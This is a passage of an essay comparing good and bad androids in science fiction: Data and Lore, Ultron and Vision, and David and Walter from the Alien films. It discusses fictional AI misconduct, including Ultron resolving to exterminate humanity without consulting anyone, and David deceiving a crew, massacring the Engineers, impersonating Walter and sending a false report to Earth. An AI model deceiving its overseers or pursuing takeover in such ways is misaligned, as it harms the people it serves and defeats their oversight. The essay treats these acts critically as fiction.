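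Lore had nothing comparable. He lived among colonists who came to fear him, spent years disassembled, and drifted in space for two years after his first meeting with Data. The twins therefore differ in experience as well as programming. When Lore privately offers to help Data become more human, Data replies that he must report the whole conversation to his captain. Soong might have programmed that answer, but it also sounds like a habit Data formed by spending most of his life in Starfleet.

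"Descent" is evidence against the idea that experience alone made Data good. His years of service and friendship did not keep him good once his ethical program was off. La Forge, strapped to the table, appealed to him, but the appeals fell on deaf ears, as Reactor puts it. Data could no longer appreciate the good times they had shared. When the program came back, his loyalty returned without his having to relearn it.

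The two accounts can be combined. Grech and colleagues discuss the psychologist Marc Hauser's theory of a "universal moral grammar", an inborn toolkit with which people build particular moral systems. If Data's ethical program is such a toolkit, Soong gave him the ability to learn right from wrong, and his colleagues taught him much of what he learned. Switching off the program would then also cut him off from those lessons. The series never describes the program in enough detail to confirm this.

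In the last scene of "Descent", Data is about to destroy the damaged emotion chip. He has wanted emotions all his life, but his friendship with La Forge matters more to him. His choice goes well beyond an ethical rule against hurting La Forge, because he is giving up his dearest wish in case he might hurt him again. La Forge stops him and says he may use the chip later: "Maybe someday, when you're ready." Data does use it in the later films.

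### The case for Lore

In "Brothers", Lore asks Soong, "Why didn't you just fix me?" Soong replies that it wasn't so easy, that building Data was the next logical step, and that he had planned to come back to Lore afterwards. *Sibling Rivalry*, an essay by a father of twins, credits Soong with trying to make peace with Lore but says he failed Lore by deactivating him and neglecting to repair his programming.

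Kunnari develops the complaint by distinguishing moral agents, whose actions can be right or wrong, from moral patients, whom others can treat rightly or wrongly. Kunnari argues that other characters hold Lore responsible for what he does while ignoring what they owe him.

Data is one of the worst offenders in this account. He won a legal hearing over his own right to choose, yet he begs Soong not to reactivate Lore. Soon after they found Lore, Data objected to calling him "it", because the word would imply that both brothers were things. He blames emotions for his own attack on La Forge but makes no such allowance for Lore, who has had them from the start.

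The charge of a double standard depends partly on whether Lore has a working ethical program, which the series left open. If he never had one, he has spent his whole life in the condition Data was in at Lore's base, and it is hard to excuse Data but not Lore. If he does have one, he could have refused to act on his feelings, as Data did after the pulse.

Mistreatment can't explain everything Lore did. He betrayed the colonists before Soong took him apart, so he wasn't avenging his disassembly. The colonists' demand that Soong shut him down may have provoked him, and Soong never says what Lore had done to frighten them. Even so, he gave all of the colony's few hundred people to the Crystalline Entity. He later tried to do the same to the Enterprise's crew, who had put him back together.

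Spiner played Lore as more than a simple villain in "Descent". In an interview that Memory Alpha quotes, he said Lore "believed in what he was doing". The writers had in mind David Koresh, the leader of the Branch Davidian sect. Lore offers the lost Borg a purpose, but he also experiments on them and leaves them with brain damage.

The complaint is strongest at the end of the story. In the first draft, Data killed Lore in self-defence during a long gunfight. The producer Michael Piller suggested something less overt, and the change made Data's choice harder to defend. In the finished episode, Data shoots Lore, who falls and is no longer a threat, and then shuts him down for good. Picard's team had restored Data's conscience with a part stolen from a Borg, and nobody asks whether something similar might work on his nearly identical brother. Lore warns that Data will never feel emotions again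 without him, and Data says he knows. Lore's last words are "I love you, brother", and Data answers, "Goodbye, Lore."

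## Ultron and Vision on film, 2015: certainty and humility

Marvel's good android, the Vision, first proves himself by betraying his maker, Ultron, whereas Bishop and Data prove themselves by staying faithful to the people they serve. The writer Roy Thomas and the artist John Buscema introduced Ultron in the comic book *The Avengers* in the summer of 1968, and the Vision a few issues later. Ultron is a robot who thinks living creatures are inferior and wants orderly machines to replace them. According to the fan encyclopedia Marvel Database, he "conceived the Vision to kill his enemies", chiefly the Avengers, a team of superheroes. The Vision attacks them as instructed, then changes sides and helps them defeat Ultron.

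Ash could have saved most of his crew by disobeying in the same way. But disobedience alone doesn't make a machine good, because Ultron had also rebelled against his maker, the scientist Hank Pym. Whether rebellion is good depends, as it does with loyalty, on who gives the orders and what they want. Pym never asked Ultron to hurt anyone, whereas Ultron built the Vision to kill.

The comics soon added a possible reason for the Vision's change of heart. Ultron had copied the Vision's mind from the recorded brain patterns of Simon Williams, a man who joined the Avengers to betray them but died saving them. The Vision also turns to the Avengers' side in his first story, so readers can credit the decision to him or to Williams.

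### One stone, two minds

In Joss Whedon's film *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), Ultron's maker is Tony Stark, the engineer who fights as Iron Man. Stark has had a vision of his teammates dead and aliens invading Earth, and he wants a program that can protect the planet without the team. He and the scientist Bruce Banner find what looks like a network of neurons in the gem of a captured alien sceptre. They spend three days trying to turn it into a peacekeeping program called Ultron. They think they have failed, but Ultron wakes up while they are at a party.

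The gem is the Mind Stone, one of six objects of immense power in Marvel's films. Marvel's *Ultron* traces the character's mind to the stone and to Stark's brain patterns, and credits him with access to all the data on Earth. Ultron reads humanity's record in moments and decides that people are the main cause of the planet's troubles. In the speech quoted at TV Tropes' *Avengers*, he tells the team that there is "only one path to peace", their extinction. He plans to lift a city into the sky and drop it like an asteroid, so that machines can inherit the Earth.

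Confusing Middle's blog post *Examining the AI Threat in Avengers* (2026) finds Ultron's conclusion sensible "from a purely logical standpoint", since without humans there would be no human suffering. But Stark wanted peace for people, who would not be alive to enjoy it. When Thor, the Norse god on the team, asks Ultron to let the Avengers keep the peace, Ultron replies, "I think you're confusing peace with quiet", which describes his own mistake better than Thor's position.

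Ultron could have asked what Stark meant. JARVIS, the program that runs Stark's house and armour, greets Ultron when he wakes and, according to the study guide Shmoop's *Avengers*, asks to be allowed to contact Stark. Ultron has existed for only a few minutes when he attacks JARVIS, and he already sees no need to check his conclusion with anyone.

He then forces a geneticist, Helen Cho, to make him a better body out of synthetic tissue and vibranium, a nearly indestructible metal, with the Mind Stone in its forehead. Wanda Maximoff, an ally who can read minds, looks into the body while he is transferring his mind to it. She sees that he means to wipe out humanity and turns against him. The Avengers capture the body before he can finish. Stark and Banner load JARVIS into it, and Thor brings it to life with lightning as Vision.

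According to Marvel's biography of Vision, JARVIS helped Stark build his early armour and operate it in battle. When Ultron attacked him, JARVIS survived by scattering himself across the internet, where he kept Ultron away from the world's nuclear launch codes. Stark explains that JARVIS had dumped his memory but kept his protocols, so he was protecting the codes without knowing who he was. In *The theology and philosophy of Avengers*, the critic SDG reasonably wonders why Stark thought Ultron would be an improvement.

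The most likely reason Vision is good and Ultron isn't is that Vision's mind came partly from JARVIS, while Ultron's came partly from Stark's brain patterns. Both minds also draw on the Mind Stone, so the stone alone can't explain the difference. Vision's body can't explain it either, because Ultron designed it for himself.

Stark's attitude hardly changes between the two attempts. He starts both in secret, and he carries on with the second after Steve Rogers (Captain America) tries to stop him. Writing about *Avengers* in *Philosophy Now*, Ventura treats Vision as a new technology built to repair the harm done by an earlier one. Stark makes the humble Vision by taking the same reckless gamble that produced Ultron, so the maker evidently does not need to be humble.

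### "Maybe I am a monster"

Vision's first act is to fly at Thor, who throws him across the room. Vision stops in front of a window, looks out at the city, and comes back to apologise. The others suspect he is Ultron in a new body. He answers that he is neither Ultron nor JARVIS. Shmoop's *Character Analysis* quotes him as adding only "I am…I am."

Plugged In, a Christian review site, and SDG both hear in Vision's words an allusion to the name God gives Moses at the burning bush. That would be a grand claim for a humble character, but in the scene he sounds like someone who starts to say what he is and finds he can't finish.

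Rogers asks Vision whose side he is on. Vision says it isn't that simple, then says he is on the side of life and Ultron isn't. Wanda objects that she looked into his head and saw annihilation, and he invites her to look again. Ripley never had a chance to inspect Bishop this way. But the archer Clint Barton says Wanda's approval means nothing to him because she was working with Ultron until recently, so an inspection would only help people who trusted the inspector.

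In the speech quoted by Shmoop, Vision then concedes, "Maybe I am a monster," and adds that he doesn't think he would know if he were one. He tells the Avengers that he is not what they are and not what they intended, so "there may be no way to make you trust me."

Vision has good reason to be humble, because Ultron also believes he is doing good. When Wanda asks whether he has come to end the Avengers, Ultron replies, in a line quoted in Shmoop's *Ultron (James Spader)*, "I've come to save the world. But also...yeah." Vision knows that his good opinion of himself is no evidence that he is safe, because a machine can sincerely believe it is good while planning an extinction. Data lacked this doubt at Lore's base, where he was mistakenly sure that he had finally stopped being a puppet.

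The Avengers have doubts like Vision's throughout the film. Birth.Movies.Death.'s *Earth's Mightiest Monsters* (2015) points out that almost all of them call themselves monsters at some point. Rogers tells the team that the fight is also about whether Ultron is right to call them monsters. Ultron judges everyone else but never wonders whether he is the monster.

But admitting a fault doesn't always make someone more careful. When Stark tells Banner, "We're monsters, buddy. You gotta own it," he is using the admission as a reason for Banner to help him make a second artificial mind, right after the first one has tried to kill them.

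Humble words are also easy to fake, as Lore showed when he flattered the Enterprise's crew. Vision's speech is a little harder to dismiss because it gives his listeners a reason not to trust him, but a clever liar might do the same to seem honest. The Avengers have known him for a few minutes, so they can't yet check his words against his conduct.

Vision is uncertain about his own nature, which he can't examine from outside, but he has no doubt that Ultron must be destroyed. He says he doesn't want to kill Ultron, who is unique and in pain, but that the pain "will roll over the Earth," and he wants to leave at once. The danger from Ultron is plain to everyone in the room, and billions of people would have died if Vision had waited until he understood himself.

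### The hammer

Vision picks up Thor's hammer, Mjolnir, and hands it to him while still talking. Only someone worthy can lift it. At the party earlier in the film, the Avengers took turns trying, and Rogers barely moved it. Ultron interrupted them to ask how they could be worthy when they were all killers. Vision, an android less than an hour old, lifts it and doesn't seem to notice that he has done anything special.

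Vision has just told the Avengers that he can't prove his character to them. When he lifts Thor's hammer, they get proof that doesn't depend on his word or on Stark's or Wanda's judgment. They stop arguing and prepare to leave.

In an interview reported in *Whedon On Avengers* (2015), Whedon said the idea for the hammer scene began as a "Do you know what would be cool?" moment. But he also needed the Avengers to take a stranger into battle, and he said the hammer "really does answer a lot of questions." He compared it to an episode of his series *Angel* in which he needed viewers to know that a man was telling the truth, so he had another character say that the man couldn't lie.

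It answers them for the plot, but it doesn't explain how Vision came to be good. BFI's *Avengers* (2015), a review from the magazine *Sight & Sound*, describes him as casually proving himself morally beyond reproach. "Casually" is fair, because viewers learn that he has passed a test before he has made any hard choice. The film doesn't explain what the hammer measures, so they can't tell which of his qualities earned the result. It might have been his humility, his courage or his concern for life.

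After the battle, Rogers and Stark raise another objection, that Vision may have lifted the hammer only because he is a machine. In the exchange quoted on IMDb, Stark says that if someone put the hammer in an elevator, it would still go up, and Rogers replies, "Elevator's not worthy." Den of Geek's *Marvel's WandaVision* interprets their argument as being that Vision's machine biology lets him bypass the magic, and notes that Thor refuses to accept it.

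Thor has the better case. An elevator raises whatever is on its floor, but Vision deliberately takes the hammer by the handle and gives it to Thor. At the party, Stark and his friend James Rhodes also tried to lift the hammer with armoured gloves, and the machinery didn't help them. That isn't decisive, because the men wearing the gloves were unworthy. Still, Rogers and Stark have a motive for their theory, because both have just failed a test that Vision passed.

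Their joke does expose the test's assumption that Vision is the kind of being that can be worthy or unworthy. People who already believe that will accept the result, but anyone who thinks he is an elaborate appliance will conclude that he lifted the hammer only as an elevator would.

Vision's goodness can be traced to JARVIS, which is a good reply to the complaint that it comes from nowhere. Looper's *How This Line From Age Of Ultron Foreshadowed Vision's Creation* says that his personality develops through his bonds with the Avengers but that JARVIS "is where it all begins". A reader commenting on Shamus Young's *The Avengers*, a blog post critical of the film, argues similarly that the Avengers stopped Ultron's upload, so the intelligence in the body came from JARVIS. On this view, the hammer only confirms a character that audiences had been watching since *Iron Man* in 2008.

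The reply works better for the launch codes than for Vision's opinions. JARVIS protected the codes with no orders and no memory of whom he served, so his protectiveness had become more than obedience to Stark. But he was dry and dutiful, and in the earlier films he rarely said much about the value of human life. Vision also denies being JARVIS. Vision may have inherited the habit of protecting people and worked out the reasons himself, but the film gives him very little time to do it.

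### "They're doomed"

The Avengers destroy the falling city before it hits the ground, and Ultron survives only in one battered drone. Vision finds the drone in the woods. He has already blocked Ultron's escape into the internet, so both know Ultron is about to die, and they talk almost amicably.

Ultron tells Vision that Stark "asked for a savior, and settled for a slave", as quoted in Goodreads' *Ultron*. Vision supposes that they are both disappointments, and Ultron laughs and agrees. Vision says humans are odd because they think order and chaos are opposites and try to control what they can't. But he also says "there is grace in their failings" and that he thinks Ultron missed it.

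Ultron says of humans, "They're doomed!" Vision agrees, but adds that "a thing isn't beautiful because it lasts" and that it is a privilege to be among them. Ultron calls him naive. Vision replies that he was born yesterday, then destroys Ultron.

Neither android expects humanity to last, so better forecasting would not have made Ultron safe. He has read everything people have recorded about themselves, and Vision doesn't correct any of his facts. Ultron treats humanity's failures as a reason to replace it, but Vision sees them as part of what makes people worth protecting while they are here.

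Vision says that Ultron "missed" something, which suggests that the grace was there to see. If he is right, Ultron's certainty may have helped cause the mistake, because he reached his verdict within minutes and afterwards looked at people only to confirm it. But the conversation doesn't show that humility would have been enough to change his mind. A slower and more modest Ultron might have looked for years and still seen nothing to admire.

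The word "slave" recalls Friedrich Nietzsche's distinction between a "master morality", which prizes strength and makes its own values, and a "slave morality" of kindness and humility, which he thought grew out of the resentment of the weak. SDG places Ultron close to master morality, because Ultron sings that he has no strings on him and believes the strong may exterminate the unfit. The Catholic bishop Robert Barron had read the whole film as an affirmation of Nietzsche, with Vision as the superman beyond good and evil. SDG disagrees, because a superman would hardly call it a privilege to live among ordinary people. He doesn't think Vision fits slave morality either, since Vision's kindness doesn't come from weakness or fear.

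SDG is right about Vision, but Ultron fits the scheme less neatly than SDG suggests. Ultron says he has no strings, yet he deeply resents his maker. When the arms dealer Ulysses Klaue takes him for one of Stark's creations, he cuts off Klaue's arm in a rage. Conciliar Post's *Yeah, what kind of monster would allow a German scientist to experiment* (2015) reads him as an angry child who wants to hurt his father, and points out that he forgets the word "children" when talking about what people create. Resentment is an emotion, so the kind of emotion each android feels is a rival explanation for the difference between Ultron and Vision. Ultron may cling to his verdict on humanity partly because he hates the man who made him.

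### Good without a restraint

Ultron's insult also misdescribes Vision's position. JARVIS called Stark "sir" and carried out his instructions. Vision takes orders from nobody in the film, and he chooses to fight beside the Avengers. Nothing suggests he has an inhibitor like Bishop's or an ethical program like Data's. If his values were bad, he would have no built-in restraint or employer to stop him, and he is strong enough to seriously threaten the rest of the team.

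Humility would not be much protection in that case. A modest machine that cared nothing for people might defer to Ultron, who is older and has read more. Vision resists him because he values human life, which is a separate trait from humility. Stark cares about people but is arrogant, and his attempt to protect everyone nearly kills them all. Humility adds to good values a readiness to be corrected before doing something irreversible. Ultron's plan is irreversible, and he has dismissed everyone who might correct him.

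Vision's next film, *Captain America: Civil War* (2016), shows the limits of that readiness. After bystanders die during an Avengers mission, the United Nations proposes to control the team. Vision agrees because he believes the Avengers' existence has helped cause the rise in superpowered threats, and he accepts that his own power might be part of the problem. But his respect for oversight also leads him to confine Wanda to the team's headquarters on Stark's orders, as Marvel's biography recounts. Vision has never claimed to be infallible, and later, distracted by an injury to Wanda, he fires at an opponent, misses and accidentally hits Rhodes, who loses the full use of his legs.

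*Avengers: Infinity War* (2018) gives better evidence of Vision's character than the hammer did, because it shows him willing to die for others and doesn't depend on how an enchantment works. The warlord Thanos wants the Mind Stone so that he can kill half of all living things. Vision proposes that Wanda destroy it, though he expects to die with it. She refuses, and the others look for a way to remove it from him safely. Thanos arrives before they can, and Vision begs Wanda to destroy it. She does, but Thanos reverses time and takes the stone anyway.

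## David and Walter, 2012 to 2017: ambition, creation and duty

Ridley Scott returned to the *Alien* series with *Prometheus* (2012), a prequel set decades before the Nostromo's last voyage. Like Vision, its android, David (Michael Fassbender), ends up with no master, but he uses his freedom to wipe out a planet's population. In the sequel, *Alien: Covenant* (2017), he meets Walter, a later model with the same face. Walter's makers had removed some of David's most human qualities, including his freedom to create.

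### A servant who outlives his maker

Peter Weyland, the founder of a huge corporation, built David as a servant and calls him a son. Weyland is dying, and he sends an expedition to find the Engineers, the aliens who created humanity, in the hope that they can prolong his life. In a recorded message to the crew, he says that David will never have a soul. David is in the room, and WhatCulture's *Prometheus* notes that he looks disappointed. Later Charlie Holloway, an archaeologist, tells David it's "a good thing you can't be disappointed". David agrees, then slips a drop of alien mutagen into Holloway's drink.

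The poisoning looks like revenge for the insult, but David was also serving his employer, as Ash did. Weyland, who is hiding on the ship, had told him to "try harder", and an android with no ambition might have responded the same way. A mock advertisement released before the film presented David's freedom from ethics and distress as a selling point.

Weyland meets an Engineer, who kills him and tears off David's head. Fanni's *David, or The Modern Frankenstein* recounts that Weyland dies whispering that there is nothing, and David replies, "I know." Elizabeth Shaw, the last human survivor, collects David's head and body. They leave for the Engineers' home planet, and nobody gives David orders after that.

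*Covenant* opens much earlier, soon after Weyland first activates David. Weyland asks how he feels, and David answers, "Alive," as quoted in The New Republic's *How the Androids Took Over the Alien Franchise*. He names himself after a copy of Michelangelo's statue and plays Wagner on the piano. He points out that Weyland is looking for his creator while David is looking at his own, and that Weyland will die but David won't. Weyland then orders him to bring the tea.

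OperaWire's *Opera Meets Film* quotes Scott saying that David "is actually human" in this scene and has emotions. If so, David had feelings and a sense of his own superiority from the start, before anyone had given him much reason to be resentful.

The main story takes place in 2104, about ten years after *Prometheus*. The Covenant, a ship carrying 2,000 sleeping colonists and more than 1,000 human embryos, picks up a signal and diverts to an unknown planet. Creatures attack the landing party, and David rescues them. He lives among thousands of dead Engineers. He says that his ship crashed and released a pathogen that killed them, and that Shaw died too.

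In fact David dropped the pathogen on the Engineers deliberately. He has spent the years since breeding creatures with it, and he used Shaw's body in the work. When the Covenant's captain, Oram, discovers the experiments, David leads him to an egg so that one of the creatures can grow inside him.

In *Advent*, a short epilogue included with the Blu-ray, David gives his own account of the massacre. In the monologue, transcribed in Film Colossus' *Literary analysis of Alien*, he calls it a gift to Shaw, with whom he says he could have built a second Eden. He says that "she refused" and asks, "What choice did I have?"

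### "Fewer complications"

Walter looks after the Covenant and its passengers. During a music lesson, he learns, or at least says aloud, what separates him from David. David has carved a flute, and he tells Walter to blow into it while he does the fingering. Walter picks it up quickly, and David says Walter has symphonies in him. Den of Geek's *Prometheus and Alien* found the scene more memorable than any of the film's gore.

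Walter says he was designed to be more attentive and efficient than every earlier model. David adds that Walter is not allowed to create even "a simple tune", which he imagines is frustrating. According to Film Colossus, Walter then explains that David "disturbed people" because he was "too human" and thought for himself, so the makers gave later models "fewer complications". David says this made them more like machines, and Walter supposes it did.

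Walter says David made people uncomfortable, but he doesn't say David hurt anyone. The Prometheus had vanished with all its crew, so the company presumably knew nothing about Holloway's drink. The company changed David's design to make a product that was easier to live with. If the change also made Walter safer, that may have been luck. Bishop described a restriction on harming people, but Walter never mentions one.

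It is also unclear whether Walter has no creative ability or has some that he can't use. Locus' *Contractual Obligations* (2017) calls him "inherently incapable of being creative". But David's phrase "not allowed" suggests an inhibitor, and according to Film Colossus, Walter seems to play spontaneously once he has learned how. If his ability is blocked, he might miss composing, whereas an android with no ambition wouldn't. David says Walter is frustrated, but Walter never says so himself.

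David has a reason to want it to be true. And Philosophy's *Nietzschean Reflections in Ridley Scott’s Alien* (2024) observes that a creative spirit chooses friends who can also create, and David has had no such friend in ten years. The lesson is partly an attempt to recruit one. It is also a strange way to set Walter free, since David begins by choosing the notes and fingering them himself.

### One wrong note

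David recites from "Ozymandias", a poem about the broken statue of a boastful king, as he surveys the city he destroyed. He credits it to Lord Byron, but Percy Bysshe Shelley wrote it. Walter corrects him later, after finding Shaw's dissected body, and adds that when one note is off, it "eventually destroys the whole symphony".

Scott seems to have meant the mistake as a sign that something is seriously wrong with David. According to a post on the fan site Scified, he told an interviewer that an artificial mind should not get such things wrong, and that for David the mistake must be akin to madness. Bolea (2018), in *Philosophy Now*, connects Walter's remark with the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer's idea that insanity is a disturbance of memory.

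Getting an author wrong is weak evidence of insanity, because sane people do it all the time. A 2017 Vague Visages essay on the film's use of art credits "Ozymandias" to Mary Shelley, the poet's wife. An android could also remember poetry perfectly and still commit a massacre.

Walter corrects David about who wrote the poem, but not about what it means, which is a much worse mistake. In the poem, the king orders the mighty to look on his works and despair, but only sand is left around his statue. Wood, in *At the Movies*, a column for the London Review of Books, says David has the message "upside down", because he regards a dead city as a triumph.

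His remark does fit David's inability to doubt himself. David is appalled to learn that he has made a mistake, and he has killed a whole population because he trusted his own judgement. If he had been more willing to consider that he might be wrong, he could have kept all his ambition and done far less damage. Humility explains this scene at least as well as lack of ambition does.

### Love or duty

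Early in the landing, Walter loses a hand protecting Daniels, an officer whose husband, the ship's first captain, has just died. David asks him, "What is that if not love?" Walter answers, "Duty."

Walter's answer doesn't settle whether he loves Daniels. He may understand his own workings no better than Bishop did, and Film Colossus points out that he repeatedly attributes his feelings to programming while Daniels insists they are genuine. David's opinion is also weak evidence, because he wants Walter on his side and an android who loves is more like him.

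Walter's actions suggest more than duty. He loses a hand protecting Daniels, although the voyage has about seven years left and 2,000 sleeping people depend on him to run the ship. A caretaker who thought only of his job would have been more careful. Daniels has also confided in him about the lakeside cabin she and her husband had planned to build on their new planet. Later, after David stabs him through the neck with a flute and leaves him for dead, Walter repairs himself and pulls David off Daniels. Duty could explain that rescue, since David threatens everyone, but by then Walter's loyalty looks personal.

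Critics disagree about how much to admire Walter. Patheos (2017) reads the film's title as a reference to solemn promises and calls Walter its most admirable character because he alone kept his covenant as well as he could. Wood is less sure, saying that Walter "knows his place" and saves people because it is his duty, while David at least wants to love and be loved, even if his love can only be murderous.

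Shaw's fate is a good reason to prefer Walter. David says he loved her, and he keeps a shrine to her, but when she refused to join his plans he used her body anyway. His love did not protect her because it did not include respecting her refusal. The Escapist describes him controlling people's bodies for his own curiosity throughout both films. Walter listens to what Daniels wants for her own life, which matters more for her than whether he calls it love.

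### Devil or mistreated son

The film likens David to the devil. Oram tells David that he met the devil as a child and has never forgotten him. In his last appeal to Walter, David asks whether he would rather "Serve in heaven or reign in hell", which *Droid Turn Devil* (2020) traces to Satan's line in John Milton's *Paradise Lost*. On this reading, David rebels because he resents his enslavement and wants the status of a creator. Bolea also compares David to Milton's Lucifer, and calls him Walter's shadow in Carl Jung's sense. But Bolea notes that the devil traditionally only undoes creation, while David wants to create as God does.

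Other critics put more blame on the people who made him. Tankard (2018), in *Robot-Satan in Alien*, calls David the artificial intelligence that "we, as careless, destructive gods, probably deserve". Tankard considers the claim that David has no soul a cruel excuse for treating him as an object, and sees real love in his care for his creatures. When Oram shoots one, David shrieks that it trusted him, showing a concern for it that Weyland never showed for David.

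Tankard accepts both readings, which are compatible because one describes what David has become and the other tries to explain how he got there. Mistreatment explains why he hates to serve, but not what he did to Shaw, who put him back together and who, he says, was the only person to treat him kindly. One Engineer's violence also doesn't explain why David killed all the rest.

Weyland makes it harder to read David as the devil. Milton's Satan rebels against a God who is supposed to be good, but David's maker is a vain man willing to sacrifice other people's lives to prolong his own. David does much the same when he turns people into material for his creatures. Wood adds that David is "not a defecting angel", since people made him to serve. If they also gave him the pride that makes service unbearable, a good part of the blame is theirs.

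Comparing David with Walter can't show how much the mistreatment mattered, because Walter was both designed differently and treated better. Daniels treats him as a friend, and nobody in the film gives a speech about whether he has a soul.

### What Walter's makers took away

David's creativity, pride and cruelty seem to be linked. He kills people to make his creations, and he makes them to prove that he is his makers' equal. Walter apparently has none of the three traits because of the change in design, so a lack of ambition looks like what distinguishes the good machine.

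But the three don't always occur together in other characters. Daniels wants to build a cabin, a creative ambition that threatens nobody. Ash made nothing, but he would have let his whole crew die.

David is also less of an artist than he thinks. His name comes from a statue, his piano piece from Wagner, and the song he sings alone in his cave from the film *Lawrence of Arabia*. Tankard calls *Covenant* a film about repurposing other people's creations. David made even his most original work, the creatures, from the Engineers' pathogen and other people's bodies. Vague Visages finds it inconsistent that someone who loves art should produce a killing machine. David's flute and drawings hurt nobody, so a restriction on using people as raw material would have prevented the harm and still let him play and draw.

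Walter is barred from composing tunes. Critics at Large (2017), a review site, raises the possibility that Scott sees himself in this android who can learn the notes but "cannot write the tune". For the passengers, it matters more that Walter also lost independence, because his makers objected to David's thinking for himself. David used his independence to kill, but an android would need the same independence to refuse an order like the one Ash received.

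Walter evidently kept some of it, since he works out that David is lying and turns down David's offer. But nobody in the film asks him to harm the crew for the company, so viewers never learn whether he could refuse his owners. A machine made safe by removing some of its capacities could be safe only as long as its owners mean well.

### The android who comes aboard

When Walter returns from apparent death, David is astonished, because his own model can't repair itself that way. They fight, and Walter gets the upper hand. David makes his appeal about heaven and hell while reaching for a knife, and the film cuts away without showing whether Walter hesitated.

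The android who then joins Daniels is David, disguised as Walter. He has Walter's short hair and American accent, and is missing a hand. According to the *Alien* wiki on Fandom, David cut off his own hand to complete the disguise. Lore had taken Data's place in a similar way, but the Enterprise's crew found out in time.

David behaves as Walter would have. When one of his creatures gets onto the ship, he helps Daniels and the pilot, Tennessee, lure it to a bay where they can blow it into space, though he had grieved when Oram shot another. Ripley came to trust Bishop because of what he did when her life depended on him, and Daniels now has similar evidence for trusting the android she thinks is Walter. While David needs the crew's trust, they can't tell from his good conduct what he will do once he no longer needs it.

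Viewers have slightly more evidence than the crew. Doux Reviews became certain of the switch when the android pressed his fingers to his lips while watching the screens, because Walter would never have made such an anxious gesture. Daniels is fighting for her life and has no reason to study his hands. BFI argues that David's scheme works only through "script contrivance" because the humans and the robots are all so inept. The crew could have questioned him before going back to sleep, but they would have needed to suspect him first, and then to ask about something that only Walter knew.

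The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction mistakenly has Walter tell David, "You're not allowed to create." In the film, David says it to Walter. The error reverses the most important difference between the two androids, and a language model that learned from that entry would learn their designs the wrong way round.

As Daniels prepares for hypersleep, she asks what their new world will be like. The android tells her, "I think if we are kind, it will be a kind world." It is a good answer, and Walter might have given it. Then she asks whether he will help her build her cabin, and he doesn't know what she means. As the pod closes over her, she realises he is David.

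Daniels's question exposes David because he wasn't there when she told Walter about the cabin. The question wouldn't have helped her judge an android she had never met. Once she is asleep, David regurgitates two alien embryos and stores them beside the human ones, then reports to Earth in Walter's name that the voyage is continuing as planned.

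## Good and bad androids in one body, 2021 to 2026

At the end of *Alien: Covenant*, David takes Walter's place, but they are still separate machines. Since 2021, writers for Marvel, *Star Trek* and *Alien* have put the good and the bad character into a single android, and only one of them can control it.

The simplest version is in a 2021 episode of *What If...?*, a Marvel cartoon series. In the film, the Avengers capture the body Ultron built for himself before he finishes moving his mind into it, and Vision later uses it to protect people. In the episode, Ultron finishes the transfer and Vision never wakes up. Ultron uses the body to kill most of the Avengers, and later everything alive in the universe. The other stories are more complicated because in each of them two characters or two loyalties have a claim on the same machine.

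### White Vision

In the series *WandaVision* (2021), Wanda is grieving for Vision, whom Thanos killed in *Infinity War*. She uses magic to turn a New Jersey town into a television sitcom and to create a new Vision as her husband. S.W.O.R.D., a government agency, has the original Vision's body. Its director, Tyler Hayward, reactivates the body with its memories blocked and sends it to kill Wanda and her husband. Fans call this android White Vision because his red skin has turned white.

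Looper's *What Happened To White Vision In The WandaVision Finale?* describes White Vision as a "soulless" shell of the original. It traces him to a 1980s comics storyline in which Vision's enemies take him apart and he comes back without emotions or colour. He and Wanda's Vision are unusual twins because he has the original body without the character, while Wanda's Vision has that character in a body with no original parts.

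Some viewers expected White Vision to turn out to be Ultron. A Screen Rant article said that would have been "needlessly cheap", because it would have given up the exchange between the two Visions for the thrill of hearing a familiar villain.

Neither Vision can beat the other, and they end up talking in the town library. White Vision says he has orders to destroy the Vision. The other Vision replies that he himself isn't the true Vision, and White Vision, who takes his orders literally, wants to hear more.

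Wanda's Vision brings up the Ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about identity. According to Plutarch, the Athenians preserved Theseus's ship by replacing each plank as it rotted, and philosophers argued over whether it was still the same ship. In the 17th century, Thomas Hobbes imagined that someone had kept all the old planks and reassembled them, so that either ship could be considered the original. White Vision is like the ship made of old planks. He concludes that neither ship is the true one, and that both are.

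The puzzle is a weak reason to stop fighting. If both androids are the Vision, his orders require him to destroy both, including himself, and if neither is, he should look for the real one. But the puzzle does show him that he doesn't know what his orders mean, so he can't yet carry them out exactly. Ash didn't have this problem because his order was clear.

Wanda's Vision then suggests that a ship's voyages may make it the true one. White Vision says he has no memories. Wanda's Vision tells him that the data is still there but someone is keeping it from him, and unlocks it with his permission. White Vision remembers his life up to his death, declares that he is Vision, and flies away without attacking anyone again.

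The puzzle got him to listen, but the memories changed what he did. There also wasn't much of a bad character to defeat. Hayward had turned a good android into a weapon by cutting him off from his memories and giving him an order, and the android stopped following the order once his memories returned.

### Lore's trophies

In the third season of *Star Trek: Picard* (2023), Data has to use his memories to overcome a much stronger opponent, his brother Lore. Data had sacrificed himself in the film *Star Trek: Nemesis* (2002), and Lore had been inactive since Data shut him down. Picard's old crew find an android that Altan Soong, the son of Data's maker, built to hold both minds. A partition keeps the brothers apart, but they compete for control of the body. When Lore gets control, he takes over systems on the crew's ship, the Titan, and helps an enemy captain seize it.

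La Forge needs Data's help to win back the ship, so he removes the partition between Data and Lore, knowing that one mind will probably overwrite the other and that Lore is the more aggressive. In the mental space they now share, Lore takes Data's memories, which appear as objects, including his Sherlock Holmes props, a holographic portrait of his dead crewmate Tasha Yar, and finally his cat, Spot. Lore treats them as trophies. Data gives them up without resisting and fades as he does. Lore seems to have won, until he finds that the memories are changing him. Data explains that they made him who he is, so by taking them Lore has been turning into Data.

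The trick is satisfying, but it assumes that a person is the sum of his memories. In "Descent", Data kept his memories of La Forge and turned on him anyway. Lore also had a lifetime of his own memories, and it isn't clear why Data's should change him and not the other way around. Perhaps it matters that Lore wanted Data's memories. He had envied Data's life for decades, and by collecting pieces of it he may have begun to care about them as Data did.

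The android who wakes up calls himself Data, but unlike the old Data, he has feelings without needing a chip. In the last episode he flies the Enterprise through a huge Borg ship on a gut feeling, visibly enjoying himself, and afterwards he tries Troi's patience by talking at length about his emotions. Some of his boldness may come from Lore.

Lore never agrees to merge with Data. Data lures him into a trap, but a generous one, because he offers him everything Lore has ever envied. Instead of switching his brother off again, Data gives him a share in his life, but Lore no longer exists as a separate person who could enjoy it.

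### Andy's module

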